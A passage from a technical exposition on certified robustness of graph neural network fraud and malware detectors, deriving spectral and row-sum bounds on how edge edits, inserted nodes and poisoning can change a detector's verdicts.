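If an integral Lipschitz filter has C = 1, its gains at eigenvalues 99 and 100 can differ by at most 1/99.5, or about 0.01. At eigenvalues 0.01 and 0.02, they can differ by up to 0.67.

Gama and colleagues argue that a better proof could not remove this restriction. Suppose a filter has gain 1 at eigenvalue 100 and gain 0 at 99. If every link weight grows by 1%, the signal that was at 99 moves to 99.99, and the filter now passes a signal it was supposed to block. So a filter sharp enough to separate the two signals is unstable under a very small change in weights.

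But a flat response can be nonzero. On the Laplacian, the high-pass filter aλ/(1 + aλ) rises from 0 at λ = 0 and levels off towards 1, and |λh′(λ)| is at most 1/4 for every a. This filter is the identity minus the low-pass filter 1/(1 + aλ), so an edit changes both filters by the same amount, and Kenlay and colleagues' exact bound, a‖E‖, covers the high-pass filter too.

The toy detector shows the same symmetry. When t, whose value is +1, gains a link from a new honest-looking account, the output of S at t falls from 0.447 to −0.212, and the output of I − S rises by the same amount, from 0.553 to 1.212. Linking to honest accounts therefore makes t harder to detect by averaging over neighbours, but easier to detect by measuring how much it differs from them.

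A filter with a flat response at high frequencies can distinguish them from low frequencies but not from each other. How much this weakens a fraud detector depends on where fraud appears in the spectrum.

### Where fraud appears in the spectrum

The main evidence comes from Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection*. They measure the energy of a signal, meaning its squared length, at each eigenvalue of the Laplacian, and summarise the distribution as

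S_high = xᵀLx / xᵀx

This is the average eigenvalue, weighted by energy. They report a "right-shift", in which anomalous nodes move energy from low to high frequencies.

The proof assumes that every node's value comes from one normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For the Laplacian D − A, the mean contributes energy only at eigenvalue zero, while the random part spreads evenly over all frequencies, so raising σ/|μ| raises the share of energy at high frequencies. This model has no separate group of fraudsters, and adding a constant to every account's value changes σ/|μ| without changing who is fraudulent, so the measurements on real data matter more than the proof.

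Tang and colleagues removed all the anomalous nodes from four datasets and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of nodes at random. The table gives the average change in S_high over all features, with the largest fall for any single feature in brackets.

| Dataset | A node is | Anomalous | Anomalies removed | Random nodes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | a reviewer | 6.87% | −0.59% (−4.19%) | +0.15% (−0.39%) |
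| YelpChi | a review | 14.53% | −1.61% (−15.4%) | −0.04% (−1.14%) |
| T-Finance | a payment account | 4.58% | −0.34% (−0.92%) | +0.09% (−0.01%) |
| T-Social | a social media account | 3.01% | −5.36% (−13.2%) | +0.08% (−0.02%) |

The direction is consistent, but the average effect is small everywhere except T-Social. For one Amazon feature, they also plotted the whole spectrum of the normalised Laplacian, which runs from 0 to 2. Removing the anomalies shifted energy to the band below 0.2 from the middle of the range, between 0.8 and 1.2, rather than from the top.

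A more recent paper, *Modeling Spectral Energy Shifts in Spatio-Temporal Graph Anomaly Detection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), disputes how general the pattern is. It describes camouflaged anomalies, such as paid reviewers who all give the same high rating, which imitate their neighbours and so move energy to low frequencies. The paper reports lower energy around anomalous YelpChi reviews than around normal ones for 26 of the 32 features in one place, and for half of them in another. Even if the smaller figure is correct, a detector tuned only to high frequencies would look for a shift in the wrong direction for many features.

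Their detector computes a high-frequency energy for each node's neighbourhood and a low-frequency energy equal to 2 minus the first. On YelpChi, its AUC (the percentage chance that it ranks a random anomaly above a random normal node) is 83.6 or 83.5 with either energy alone and 88.1 with both. Since each energy determines the other, the gain can't come from additional frequency information. It probably comes from the trained component that chooses between them feature by feature.

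*FoundAna* (2026), which presents a detector intended to work across many graphs, reuses the filters from the 2022 design and cites the right-shift as the reason. Tang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume that all edges are trustworthy, so neither study shows where fraud would appear if an attacker had chosen some of them.

### Low-pass networks on fraud graphs

If fraudsters link mostly to honest accounts, averaging over neighbours should make the fraudsters harder to find. The table compares a network that ignores links (MLP), a graph convolutional network (GCN), which is mainly low-pass, and BWGNN, Tang and colleagues' detector built from band-pass filters. Each model trained on 40% of the nodes. The last two columns are AUC scores from Liu and colleagues' reruns, which used the same split.

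| Dataset | MLP, 2022 | GCN, 2022 | BWGNN, 2022 | GCN, 2026 | BWGNN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 89.8 | 83.5 | 98.1 | 82.2 | 96.2 |
| YelpChi | 66.5 | 56.5 | 84.0 | 58.9 | 84.3 |
| T-Finance | 87.2 | 64.4 | 94.4 | 85.6 | 93.1 |
| T-Social | 57.0 | 87.4 | 95.2 | 78.8 | 94.3 |

In the 2022 results, the GCN did worse than the network that ignored links on three of the four datasets. Low-pass filtering lost information that was in the accounts' own features. On T-Social, the links helped a great deal, even with low-pass filters. The 2026 reruns rank GCN and BWGNN in the same order, though the gap on T-Finance shrinks from 30 points to under 8.

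Tang and colleagues attribute the GCN's poor results to its low-pass response. Liu and colleagues' results suggest a further cause. When they replaced the GraphSAGE network inside their detector with a GCN, its AUC on YelpChi fell from 88.1 to 63.7. They attribute the drop to the GCN keeping less of a node's own information than GraphSAGE does when it aggregates information from neighbours.

A graph filter keeps a node's own value through the term h₀I, which has a flat frequency response and whose output doesn't change when edges are edited. A low-pass detector could therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by adding such a term, without making the filter less stable.

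### Whether nonlinearities get round the restriction

Gama and colleagues address the problem of high frequencies by arguing that a network's nonlinearities move some of the high-frequency energy to low frequencies, where stable filters in the next layer can pick it up. They say this is why graph neural networks can be both stable and discriminating when linear filters can't.

On a graph of two linked accounts, for example, the signal (1, −1) is purely high-frequency. ReLU turns it into (1, 0), which is the sum of ½(1, 1) and ½(1, −1), so a quarter of the original energy moves to the low frequency. ReLU turns the opposite signal, (−1, 1), into (0, 1), which has the same low-frequency part, ½(1, 1). A low-pass filter in the next layer therefore gives both accounts 0.5 in either case. The network can now detect that the accounts disagree, which it could not do without ReLU, but it can't identify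 the odd one out.

A detector has to identify individual accounts. On larger graphs the low-frequency eigenvectors carry more information about position, but they vary slowly across links, so they don't separate an account well from its neighbours. Here too, a flat term that keeps each account's own value would supply the missing information.

The reply also requires filters of sufficiently high order. Ruiz and colleagues note that the stability results cover networks whose filters reach one step per layer, such as the GCN, but that the argument about discrimination does not cover them. A one-step filter has a straight-line response, so it can't be steep near zero and flat elsewhere.

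### The Lipschitz constant of a band-pass detector

Another reply is that the flatness condition is mild on a normalised operator. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are at most 2, so a filter with Lipschitz constant C meets the integral Lipschitz condition with a constant of at most 2C.

BWGNN makes it possible to check how large these constants are in a real detector. Its filters, called Beta wavelets, have the response

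h(λ) = (λ/2)^p (1 − λ/2)^q / (2B), where B = p! q!/(p + q + 1)!

The sum p + q is the order of the filters, and the detector runs all the filters of one order in parallel. Tang and colleagues used order 2 on YelpChi, Amazon and T-Finance. The middle filter, with p = q = 1, is

h(λ) = 1.5λ − 0.75λ²

The filter h(λ) is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 2 and peaks at 0.75 at λ = 1, in the band where the Amazon anomalies appeared. Its slope, 1.5 − 1.5λ, runs from 1.5 to −1.5, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.5. The maximum of |λh′(λ)| is 3, at λ = 2.

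These constants are small, and the filter also has a tight exact bound. Substituting L = I − S turns the filter into 0.75(I − S²), so the polynomial bound Σ k|h_k| ‖E‖ is 1.5‖E‖. The coefficients h_k must be those of the polynomial in S, not L. Nguyen and colleagues give a version of the bound for powers of L, which is 4.5‖E‖ for the same filter. The gains lie between 0 and 0.75, so a bound above 0.75 is vacuous.

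| Edit | ‖E‖ | Bound on the filter's change |
|---|---|---|
| Link between two accounts in a graph where all have 100 links | at most 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Link from t to w, which has 10 links | 0.184 | 0.28 |
| Link from t to an account with no other links | 0.58 | 0.87 (vacuous) |

For the link to w, PPNP's low-pass filter with α = 0.85 has a vacuous bound of 1.04, whereas this band-pass filter has an informative one. Detecting mid-frequency fraud therefore doesn't in itself make a filter unstable. The bound in the last row is uninformative because of the size of the edit.

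Filters with narrower bands can have larger Lipschitz constants. The other two filters of order 2 also have a constant of 1.5, but the largest constant for order m is m(m + 1)/4, which is 7.5 for the order-5 detector used on T-Social. Tang and colleagues found that higher orders improved detection on T-Social but made no significant difference on T-Finance beyond order 2. An operator can therefore check whether steeper filters improve detection on their own data.

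### Communities and large numbers of rewired links

Nguyen and colleagues asked whether a filter can stay stable when a large share of the links change. Their answer relies on communities. If a graph consists of k groups with no links between them, its Laplacian has k zero eigenvalues, with eigenvectors that are constant on each group. Adding a few links between the groups raises these eigenvalues only slightly. A low-pass filter that keeps only those k frequencies depends on the communities and hardly at all on individual links.

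Let g be the filter's largest gain below its cut-off frequency, c its Lipschitz constant there, and η its low-pass ratio. Write Λ_k and V_k for the k smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, with hats for the attacked graph. Their theorem is

‖H(S) − H(Ŝ)‖ ≤ 2gη + c‖Λ_k − Λ̂_k‖ + 2g‖V_k − V̂_k‖

The number of edits doesn't appear. The theorem requires a single cut-off that separates the k smallest eigenvalues from the rest in both graphs.

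They apply it to stochastic block models, random graphs in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on their communities. For two communities of equal size and the Laplacian D − A, let the chance of a link be β log n/n between communities and (α + β) log n/n within them. If the communities are distinct enough that √α − √β > √2, and the rewiring keeps these probabilities, the last two terms of the bound vanish as n grows, leaving only 2gη.

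Simulations with α = 13 and β = 2 rewired 10%, 50% or 90% of the links. With 2,000 nodes, each node has about 57 links inside its community and 8 outside. The low-pass filter e^(−L/log n) changed less as the graph grew, while the high-pass filter e^(L/log n) changed by around 100,000.

That comparison exaggerates the advantage of low-pass filters. A filter with positive gains can change by 100,000 only if its gain reaches 100,000, whereas the low-pass filter's gain never exceeds 1. The filter I − e^(−L/log n) is also high-pass, but its gains are at most 1 and it changes by exactly as much as the low-pass filter. Their stability comes from their flat response above the cut-off. With the normalised Laplacian, where the gains stay moderate, both tested filters became more stable as the graph grew.

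They also tested a real email network of 1,005 researchers in 42 departments, with 25,571 links. They deleted a share of the links within each department and between each pair of departments, then added the same number back at random within that department or pair. Low-pass filters stayed stable throughout. Like the simulations, this test preserves the community structure by design.

An attacker can break the condition by creating a community. In a graph with two communities, as in the simulations, two eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian lie below the cut-off of about 1/2 that Nguyen and colleagues suggest. If 25 new accounts all link to one another and one of them has a single link to the rest of the graph, they add a third eigenvalue below the cut-off, at about 0.002, and the theorem no longer applies. This attack takes 301 links, fewer than the average of 2,120 that the fraud gangs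 studied by Choi and colleagues could add on YelpChi.

An attacker can also leave the communities intact and change a single account's score. Suppose 10,000 accounts form two separate, dense communities of equal size, one suspicious (+1) and one honest (−1). An ideal low-pass filter on D − A, with gain 1 below the cut-off and 0 above, gives each account its community's average. An account with 10 links in the suspicious community therefore scores +1. If it adds 30 links to honest accounts, its score becomes about (10 − 30)/40 = −0.5, because each entry in a low-frequency eigenvector is close to the average of its neighbours' entries. Eleven added links would be enough to make the score negative.

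Yet the filter as a whole has changed by only about 0.015 in operator norm. That norm measures the largest change in output for an input of length 1. An input of 10,000 values of ±1 has length 100, so one score can move by as much as 1.5. The verdict reverses even though the theorem holds, so low-pass filters that are stable in this sense are not necessarily robust to an attacker who wants to hide one account.

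### Training filters to meet the condition

The training penalty of Gama and colleagues, which cost no accuracy on their film ratings, discourages steep filters but doesn't enforce a limit.

Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021) constrain the filters' spectral response directly in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*. After each training step, they adjust every filter's coefficients h_k so that its gain h(λ) stays below a chosen limit at a listed set of eigenvalues. This controls sensitivity to changes in node values. To control sensitivity to changes in the graph, they apply the same procedure to λh′(λ), which is also a polynomial, with coefficients k h_k. They contrast this with the constrained learning of Cerviño and colleagues, whose primal–dual algorithm doesn't guarantee that the trained network satisfies its constraints.

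When the graph can change, the defender doesn't know the eigenvalues in advance, so Arghal and colleagues sample them at random. They prove that with enough samples, the limit probably holds for nearly all eigenvalues. For a filter with five coefficients, their formula requires about 16,300 samples for 99% confidence that at most 1% of eigenvalues violate the limit. They used 1,000 samples in one experiment.

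A guarantee of this kind is weak against an attacker, who may be able to produce a graph with eigenvalues in the remaining 1%. The adjustment step limits the coefficients in a rotated coordinate system rather than the gains, so a filter with K coefficients can exceed the intended limit by a factor of up to √K. A defender can check the result without sampling. On a normalised operator, this only requires finding the steepest slope of a one-variable polynomial between the known bounds on the eigenvalues.

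Arghal and colleagues report that their constrained networks lost very little accuracy on clean data and performed about as well against adversarial noise as networks trained to resist it. The tasks were locating the source of a signal in a network and steering a flock of agents, and the noise affected only node values. These results don't show how much accuracy a fraud detector would lose under the constraint, or how much the constraint would help against edited links.

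BWGNN offers more relevant evidence because its filters are fixed and their constants known before training, whereas ChebyNet learns its filter coefficients. In the reruns by Liu and colleagues, BWGNN's AUC was within half a point of ChebyNet's on Amazon, YelpChi and T-Finance, and about 21 points higher on T-Social. Using fixed filters therefore lost almost no AUC on these datasets. However, BWGNN still has trained layers before and after its filters, and their weights can amplify any change the filters let through.

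## From the filter bound to the verdict on one account or program

A filter bound limits the combined change in all accounts' outputs when someone edits the graph. To get a guarantee for one account, a defender has to carry that bound through the weights and nonlinearities of every layer, then compare the result with the margin of that account's score. Much of the precision is lost in these steps, mostly in the comparison with a single score.

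### Adding up the change layer by layer

Theorem 4 of Gama and colleagues covers a network Φ with L layers, one input value per node, F features in each hidden layer and one output value per node. It assumes that every filter's gain lies between −1 and 1, that the edit changes each filter by at most Δε, and that the nonlinearity never increases the distance between two numbers. For an input of length 1,

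‖Φ(S, x) − Φ(Ŝ, x)‖ ≤ Δ L F^(L−1) ε + O(ε²)

With 64 features, the factor L·F^(L−1) is 128 for two layers and 12,288 for three.

The proof follows the change from layer to layer. Beyond the first layer, a filter receives an input that has already changed and applies a matrix that has changed too. If H and x become Ĥ and x̂, then

Hx − Ĥx̂ = (H − Ĥ)x + Ĥ(x − x̂)

The term (H − Ĥ)x is new error from this layer, and Ĥ(x − x̂) is error inherited from earlier layers, which Ĥ cannot increase. In the first layer, each feature changes by at most Δε. Each second-layer feature sums F filtered inputs, each with up to Δε of new error and Δε of inherited error, so it changes by at most 2FΔε. Second-layer features can have length F, so the bound after the third layer is F(FΔε + 2FΔε) = 3F²Δε.

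None of these steps drops a higher-order term, so the O(ε²) term comes entirely from the filter theorems. If the defender starts from an exact filter bound, such as (Σ k|h_k|)‖E‖ or C‖E‖_F, the bound for the whole network is also exact.

The factor F^(L−1) partly reflects the scale of the output. Under the same assumptions, the output can have length up to F^(L−1), so no edit can change it by more than 2F^(L−1), and the bound becomes vacuous when LΔε exceeds 2. Relative to this maximum change, depth adds only a factor of L to the bound. But the output reaches its maximum length only if every filter applies its maximum gain and all the features reinforce one another. Real outputs and margins are usually much smaller, and the bound doesn't shrink with them. Gama and colleagues call it quite loose.

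### Using the trained weights

For graph convolutional networks, the trained weights give a much better constant. Kenlay and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, consider layers of the form X_l = ReLU(S X_(l−1) Θ_l), where S is the normalised matrix with self-links. If there are d features and each has length 1 over all the nodes, then

‖X_L − X̂_L‖_F ≤ √d · L · ‖E‖ · ‖Θ_1‖ ‖Θ_2‖ ⋯ ‖Θ_L‖

The proof splits the change in the same way, but it treats all the features as one matrix. Because ‖S‖ is 1 before and after the attack, only the weight matrices, not the graph, can amplify an inherited error. The bound is exact. It also applies to class probabilities, because softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, doesn't increase distances.

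We can compare the two results by writing a graph convolutional layer in the form Theorem 4 uses. The filter from feature g to feature f is then θλ, where θ is one entry of the weight matrix, and the gain condition requires |θ| ≤ 1. With a single input and a single output, the product of the weight norms is at most F^(L−1), which it reaches when every weight is 1. If the weight matrices have orthonormal rows or columns, the product is 1, and three layers multiply ‖E‖ by 3 instead of 12,288.

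An operator can measure the weight norms of an existing detector or control them during training. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) links the expected robustness of graph convolutional networks to orthonormal weights and presents GCORN, a network trained to have weights close to orthonormal. The work mainly targets attacks on node features, and expected robustness is an average, so the link alone does not certify a single verdict. But small weight norms also reduce the worst-case bound above.

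Zhang and colleagues derive a smaller multilayer bound by taking into account how the node values correlate, but it limits only the expected change.

### The flagged account's verdict

In the running example, account t has two suspicious neighbours with 10 links each, and its score is 0.447. The table shows what happens when t gains links to honest-looking accounts. The row sum is the sum of the absolute changes in t's row of the normalised matrix.

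| New links at t | Row sum | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, to an account that had 10 links | 0.256 | 0.191 | Flagged |
| Two, to accounts that had 10 links | 0.433 | 0.015 | Flagged |
| Three, to accounts that had 10 links | 0.569 | −0.122 | Not flagged |
| One, to an account that had 1 link | 0.490 | −0.043 | Not flagged |
| One, to a fresh account with no links | 0.659 | −0.212 | Not flagged |

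All node values are 1 or −1, so the score cannot move by more than the row sum. Here it moves by exactly that amount, because every change lowers the score. The new neighbours add negative terms, and t's higher degree shrinks the positive terms from the old neighbours.

With two links, the row sum of 0.433 is below the margin of 0.447. The row sum falls as the new neighbours' degrees rise, so t is certified to stay flagged if the attacker adds at most two links at t, both to accounts that already have at least 10 links. With three such links, the row sum exceeds the margin and the verdict changes. The row-sum test is therefore exact for this set of edits.

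For a single link, the test passes for any account that already has at least two links, with a row sum of at most 0.415. It fails for accounts with one link or none, and the table shows that both cases defeat the detector. So no theorem can certify a budget of one arbitrary link. If the attacker can delete links, a budget of two also fails, since t can remove both of its links and leave the detector nothing to add up.

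The operator norm gives a much looser bound for the same edits. Linking t to an account with 10 links gives ‖E‖ = 0.184. With 10,000 accounts, the vector of values has length 100, so the bound allows t's score to change by 18. If t is linked to a fresh account instead, the bound is at least 58. Both bounds are too large to certify anything, because the score of an account with three links can never exceed √3, or about 1.73.

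The norm bound has to allow for the whole change falling on t. A defender can tighten it by counting only the accounts that can affect t. After one new link, t has three neighbours, whose values form a vector of length √3, and the limit falls from 18 to 0.32. That is low enough to certify t against one new link, but not two, for which the same calculation gives at least 0.465, just above the margin. The number of accounts that can affect t grows quickly with the depth of the network. If every account has 10 links, three layers can reach about 1,000 accounts.

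The difference is even larger on YelpChi. Adding the 2,120 links of an average fraud gang changes the output of the filter λ/‖A‖ by at most 0.39 for an input of length 1. With values of ±1 for 45,900 reviews, the input has length 214, so the limit on the change in one review's score is 83. But this filter only adds up the neighbours' values and divides by ‖A‖, which is at least 168. A gang member gains at most 25 links, so its score changes by at most 25/168, or 0.15. A review with the average 168 links, nearly all to suspicious reviews, could have a score close to 1 and keep its verdict.

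In experiments, the total change in a network's output was also a poor guide to how many verdicts changed. Zhang and colleagues made 1,000 edge edits to the Cora citation network and tested a simplified graph isomorphism network, which sums the vectors of each node's neighbours without normalising. Random edits moved the output by 974 on average and reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8%. An attack designed to maximise the worst-case output change moved it by 16,901 but reduced accuracy only to 73.8%, plausibly because it concentrated the output change on a few nodes, where even a large change can overturn only a few verdicts. Zhang and colleagues' own attack moved the output by 43,565 and reduced accuracy to 56.7%.

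### Row sums in deeper networks

Row sums gave an exact answer for one layer, but using them throughout the network is difficult because they can be very large, even for a normalised matrix. For a hub with 1,000 neighbours that have no other links, each neighbour's entry in the hub's row is 1/√1000, and the row sums to 31.6. If every node value is between −1 and 1, the hub's value after one layer can reach 31.6.

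A bound based only on the largest row sum includes this growth at every layer, so it multiplies the largest row change by 2 × 31.6, or about 63, for two layers and by 3 × 31.6², or 3,000, for three. A bound based on the operator norm avoids this growth because ‖S‖ stays at 1, but it again includes the factor for the number of accounts.

Multiplying the row sums exaggerates the growth. In this star-shaped graph, values grow on the way to the hub and shrink on the way back, so every row of S² sums to exactly 1. For a known graph, a defender can use this cancellation by computing the powers of S directly, but has to repeat the calculation for every graph the attacker could create.

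Plain averaging over neighbours works better. Each row of the averaging matrix D⁻¹A contains d entries of 1/d and sums to 1, so no layer amplifies the largest node value. If an account with d links gains k more, its old entries fall from 1/d to 1/(d + k), for a total change of k/(d + k). The new entries add another k/(d + k). The row therefore changes by

2k/(d + k)

The degrees of the new neighbours don't appear in this formula. If the toy detector used averaging, t would start with a score of 1. One link to an honest-looking account would reduce it to 1/3, whether that account was fresh or had 1,000 links. A second link would bring the score to 0 and remove the flag. Averaging removes the extra influence of fresh accounts, but t is still vulnerable because it has only two neighbours.

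On a denser graph, the formula certifies more edits but is no longer exact. Suppose an account has 168 neighbours, 101 suspicious and 67 honest. Its average is 34/168, or 0.202, and the row change stays below that for up to 18 new links, but the verdict holds for up to 33. The bound is pessimistic because it treats the existing honest neighbours as if they were suspicious, in which case diluting them would always lower the score.

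The averaging bound carries through layers without any factor for the size of the graph. Let R be the greatest length of any account's feature vector, W the product of the weight norms, and r_u the row change at account u. Splitting the change as before shows that, for two layers, t's output changes by at most

R W (r_t + the average of r_v over t's neighbours after the attack)

A third layer adds a similar average over accounts two steps away. The bound is exact, requires no eigenvectors, and doesn't need the averaging matrix to be symmetric. The largest possible change is 2RW.

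In a graph of 45,900 reviews with 168 links each, adding one link between two reviews changes t's output by at most 0.012RW, or 0.018RW if the new neighbour is a fresh review. For a two-layer graph convolutional network with the same weights, the operator-norm bound is at least 2.5RW, which is vacuous.

The bound also covers new reviews whose features the attacker chooses, provided their feature vectors are no longer than R. An unlinked review has no effect on t, so the defender can treat each new review as having had its final features from the start.

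The limit is weaker against a whole fraud gang. Suppose t links to all 25 new reviews, and the gang uses its other 2,095 links to connect those reviews to t's neighbours. The row change at t is 0.26, the new reviews contribute 0.13 and the altered neighbours 0.12, so the total is about 0.51RW. If the detector gives a single score with a threshold of zero, that score must exceed about half its largest possible value to be certified. An operator has to measure whether a trained detector produces many such scores.

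### Pooling over a program with inserted functions

For a malware detector, the guarantee concerns the pooled vector from the readout. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for sum, average and maximum pooling. When an attacker changes the node features given to a graph convolutional network, the bound for sum pooling grows with the total number of weighted paths through the graph. The bound for average pooling is the same expression divided by the number of nodes. The bound for maximum pooling depends mainly on the node with the most weighted paths.

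Dividing the bound by n doesn't necessarily make average pooling more robust than sum pooling. If the final classifier is linear with a threshold of zero, the average-pooled score is the sum-pooled score divided by n, so averaging shrinks the margin by the same factor as the bound. The two detectors then give the same verdict on every program, although comparing their bounds alone would rank the average-pooled detector far above the other.

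These results also measure average risk and require the number of nodes to stay the same. Gama and colleagues state the latter restriction for Theorem 4 too. Malware authors who insert functions are outside both results, but for average pooling the missing bound is short enough to derive. Let a program have n functions whose vectors have length at most M, and let the attacker insert m more with the same limit. If c_i bounds the change in the vector of original function i, the pooled vector moves by at most

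(2mM + Σ c_i)/(n + m)

The sum Σ c_i accounts for new calls between old and inserted functions. A linear score with a weight vector of length 1 can't exceed M, so the bound certifies nothing once the attacker can double the number of functions, even when this sum is zero.

A defender can get a sharper result by looking at the scores of individual functions. Suppose the original functions have an average score of s, the most benign-looking function that an attacker can insert scores −a, and the original vectors don't change. The program stays flagged exactly when

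n s > m a

For n = 1,000, s = 0.5 and a = M = 1, the program stays flagged with up to 499 insertions, while the norm bound certifies only 333. If no insertable function scores below −0.1 (a = 0.1), the program stays flagged with up to 4,999 insertions, more than the 2,500 to 3,500 functions that *PhantomCall* inserted at each place in a program. Such a bound on a is hard to prove because attackers choose the instructions inside the new functions.

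With sum pooling, the verdict condition is the same when the threshold is zero, but there is no limit on how far the pooled vector can move. With maximum pooling, one inserted function can raise every entry of the pooled vector, but insertion cannot lower any entry if the original vectors stay the same. In that case, added functions can never make a classifier with only non-negative weights on those entries miss a program it had detected. The drawback is that one suspicious-looking function can cause a false alarm, no matter how many harmless functions the program contains.

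Ennadir and colleagues instead propose pooling by the dominant singular vector, the main direction shared by the node vectors. They report that this is more robust than the standard methods and has competitive accuracy on unattacked graphs. Mass insertion would probably defeat this as well. If the attacker inserts more than n functions that all have the same vector of length M, at right angles to the original vectors, their direction becomes the dominant one.

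*Tree Mover's Distance* (2022) instead measures the distance between graphs of unequal size directly. It compares the trees of neighbours that a network processes from each node, and bounds the change in the network's output by the distance between the two graphs. When a node is deleted, the bound depends on the size of that node's tree and the tree's distance from a blank one. The distance is symmetric, so the bound also covers an inserted node. A defender can add up the bounds for many insertions, but the total grows with every function added and soon exceeds any fixed margin.

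### Detector components that the theorems do not cover

The filter theorems assume a fixed rule for combining neighbours, one graph and unchanged weights. Many deployed detectors break at least one of these assumptions. A certificate in *AGNNCert* (2025) works with any graph neural network because it runs the network on many subgraphs and takes a vote. It covers edited edges, injected nodes and changed features, but it guarantees only the verdict of the vote, not the one the same detector would give on the full graph. The arguments above also give some bounds for the detector run on the full graph.

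**Attention.** An attention layer sets link weights from node features. In the first layer those features are fixed, and a bound is still easy to obtain. Suppose the layer gives each link a raw score between −a and a, then applies softmax so that the weights sum to 1. Adding k links to an account with d links changes its row by at most

2k e^(2a)/(d + k e^(2a))

For a = 0, this is the formula for plain averaging. For one new link among 168, it gives 0.012 when a = 0, 0.084 when a = 1 and 1.4 when a = 3. An attacker who can attract attention to a new account therefore gains much more influence than the account's share of the links would give. In later layers, altered features also change the weights of unedited links, and a full bound has to include that effect.

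If a detector with learned neighbour selection, such as CARE-GNN, averages only the r most similar neighbours, each new link can replace at most one of them, so k new links change the first-layer row by at most 2k/r. This bound is weaker than the one for averaging over all neighbours because r is smaller than d.

Deeper layers are harder to bound. Two neighbours with opposite values might have similarities of 0.501 and 0.500. A tiny change in their features can then reverse their order and change which one is selected, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. A bound needs either a gap between the similarities that the attack cannot close or a gradual selection rule instead of a cut-off.

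A fraud graph may have several types of link, such as a shared device or a shared address, each with its own matrix S_j and weights Θ_j. Kenlay and colleagues' argument still works if the layer adds the filtered results. The largest ‖E_j‖ replaces ‖E‖, and the sum of the norms ‖Θ_j‖ replaces ‖Θ‖ in each layer. With three link types, three layers and weight norms of 1, the product of the weight terms rises from 1 to 27.

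Splitting the links by type also lowers each node's degree within a relation, so an edit changes the normalised matrix more. The budget should also account for the fact that one purchased device could create links of several types at once. If the detector uses attention to combine the relations, the simple sum no longer applies.

**Retraining on attacked data.** A bound for fixed weights no longer applies after retraining, but other certificates cover this case. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proves that a voting classifier keeps its prediction after training on a perturbed set of graphs, up to a stated perturbation size. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) covers false training labels together with edited links, counting each changed label and each added or deleted edge as one unit.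 A fraudster who gets three accounts mislabelled as honest and buys two links therefore uses five units. The certificate also covers the common case where the account being classified is part of the training graph. Both certificates require the operator to build the voting system before the attack, because neither applies to an ordinary detector that has already been retrained.

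## Certificates computed by optimisation and exact search

The bounds so far summarise all the attacker's possible edits with one number, such as ‖E‖ or a row sum, and that number has to account for edits that do no damage. A defender can instead search directly for the worst set of edits and check whether the margin stays positive.

Checking every possible perturbed graph is feasible only for very small budgets. There are 166,167,000 ways to edit three of 1,000 candidate edges, and checking them all takes 46 hours at one millisecond per graph. Checking every set of five edits would take 261 years.

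There is probably no exact verification method that is fast on every input. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) prove in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* that checking whether a prediction withstands every set of edge deletions within a budget is coNP-complete, even for one fixed two-layer network. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem in the graph. Suppose a node's neighbours have the values 4, 7, 9, 15 and −16, and its prediction changes only if the remaining values sum to zero. The attacker then has to find positive values that add up to 16. This is easy with four positive values, but no known method is fast for every list of several hundred large numbers. Practical methods therefore handle only restricted networks, compute only a lower bound on the margin, or take too long in some cases.

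### Random walks and local budgets

Bojchevski and Günnemann restrict the network to a variant of PPNP, which spreads each node's own logits over the graph. They replace PPNP's symmetric matrix with the averaging matrix D⁻¹A, so the weights that node t gives to the other nodes are the personalised PageRank of t. Each weight is the share of time that a walker spends at that node if it follows a random edge with probability α and otherwise jumps back to t. The margin of t is the weighted average of the margins that the nodes have from their features alone, so an attacker who edits edges changes only the weights.

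Let r_i be the amount by which node i's own features favour the rival class, and let x_i be the total of these amounts that a walker starting at i expects to collect before the next jump. Then

x = r + α D⁻¹A x

The algorithm solves this equation for the current graph and compares each candidate neighbour j of node i with the average of x over i's current neighbours. Adding an edge to j helps the attacker if x_j is above that average, and deleting one helps if x_j is below it. The algorithm picks the most helpful edits that the local budget allows at each node, then repeats the process until the edits stop changing. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this finds the true worst case in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The best edits are the same whichever node is the target, so two runs, one per class, are enough to check whether each account's classification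 is robust in a two-class fraud detector.

The method covers edge additions and deletions, and it has no depth limit because the walk can be arbitrarily long. Its drawback is that a local budget of one edit per node allows 10,000 edits at once in a graph of 10,000 accounts, far more than someone hiding a single bot would make. A defender can limit the total by marking only a few edges as fragile.

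Adding a cap on the total number of edits makes the problem NP-hard. To handle this, Bojchevski and Günnemann insert an auxiliary node for every fragile edge, which turns the attacker's options into separate yes-or-no choices. They express the total budget through quadratic constraints and relax the problem to a convex one, whose solution gives only a lower bound on the worst-case margin.

Edges in this model are directed, and the local budget counts those that leave a node. An undirected link consists of two directed edges, one leaving each endpoint. The certificate remains valid for undirected links if each node's budget covers its own outgoing edges, but the worst-case graph may contain one-way links that no attacker could create.

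### Graph convolutional networks and half-deleted edges

A graph convolutional network alternates between mixing features and spreading them across the graph. Its second layer multiplies an unknown matrix entry by a hidden value that depends on other unknown entries, which makes the problem bilinear. Zügner and Günnemann addressed this problem with bilinear programming in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations* (2020). According to *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023), their guarantee covers only edge deletions and extends to any cost per deletion without a new derivation.

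A small case shows what a relaxation of such a product loses. Let a be 1 if an edge stays and 0 if the attacker deletes it. Let h be the neighbour's hidden value, which lies between l and u, and let p = ah be the message that arrives. A standard linear relaxation allows a to take any value from 0 to 1 and requires

l a ≤ p ≤ u a

h − u(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ h − l(1 − a)

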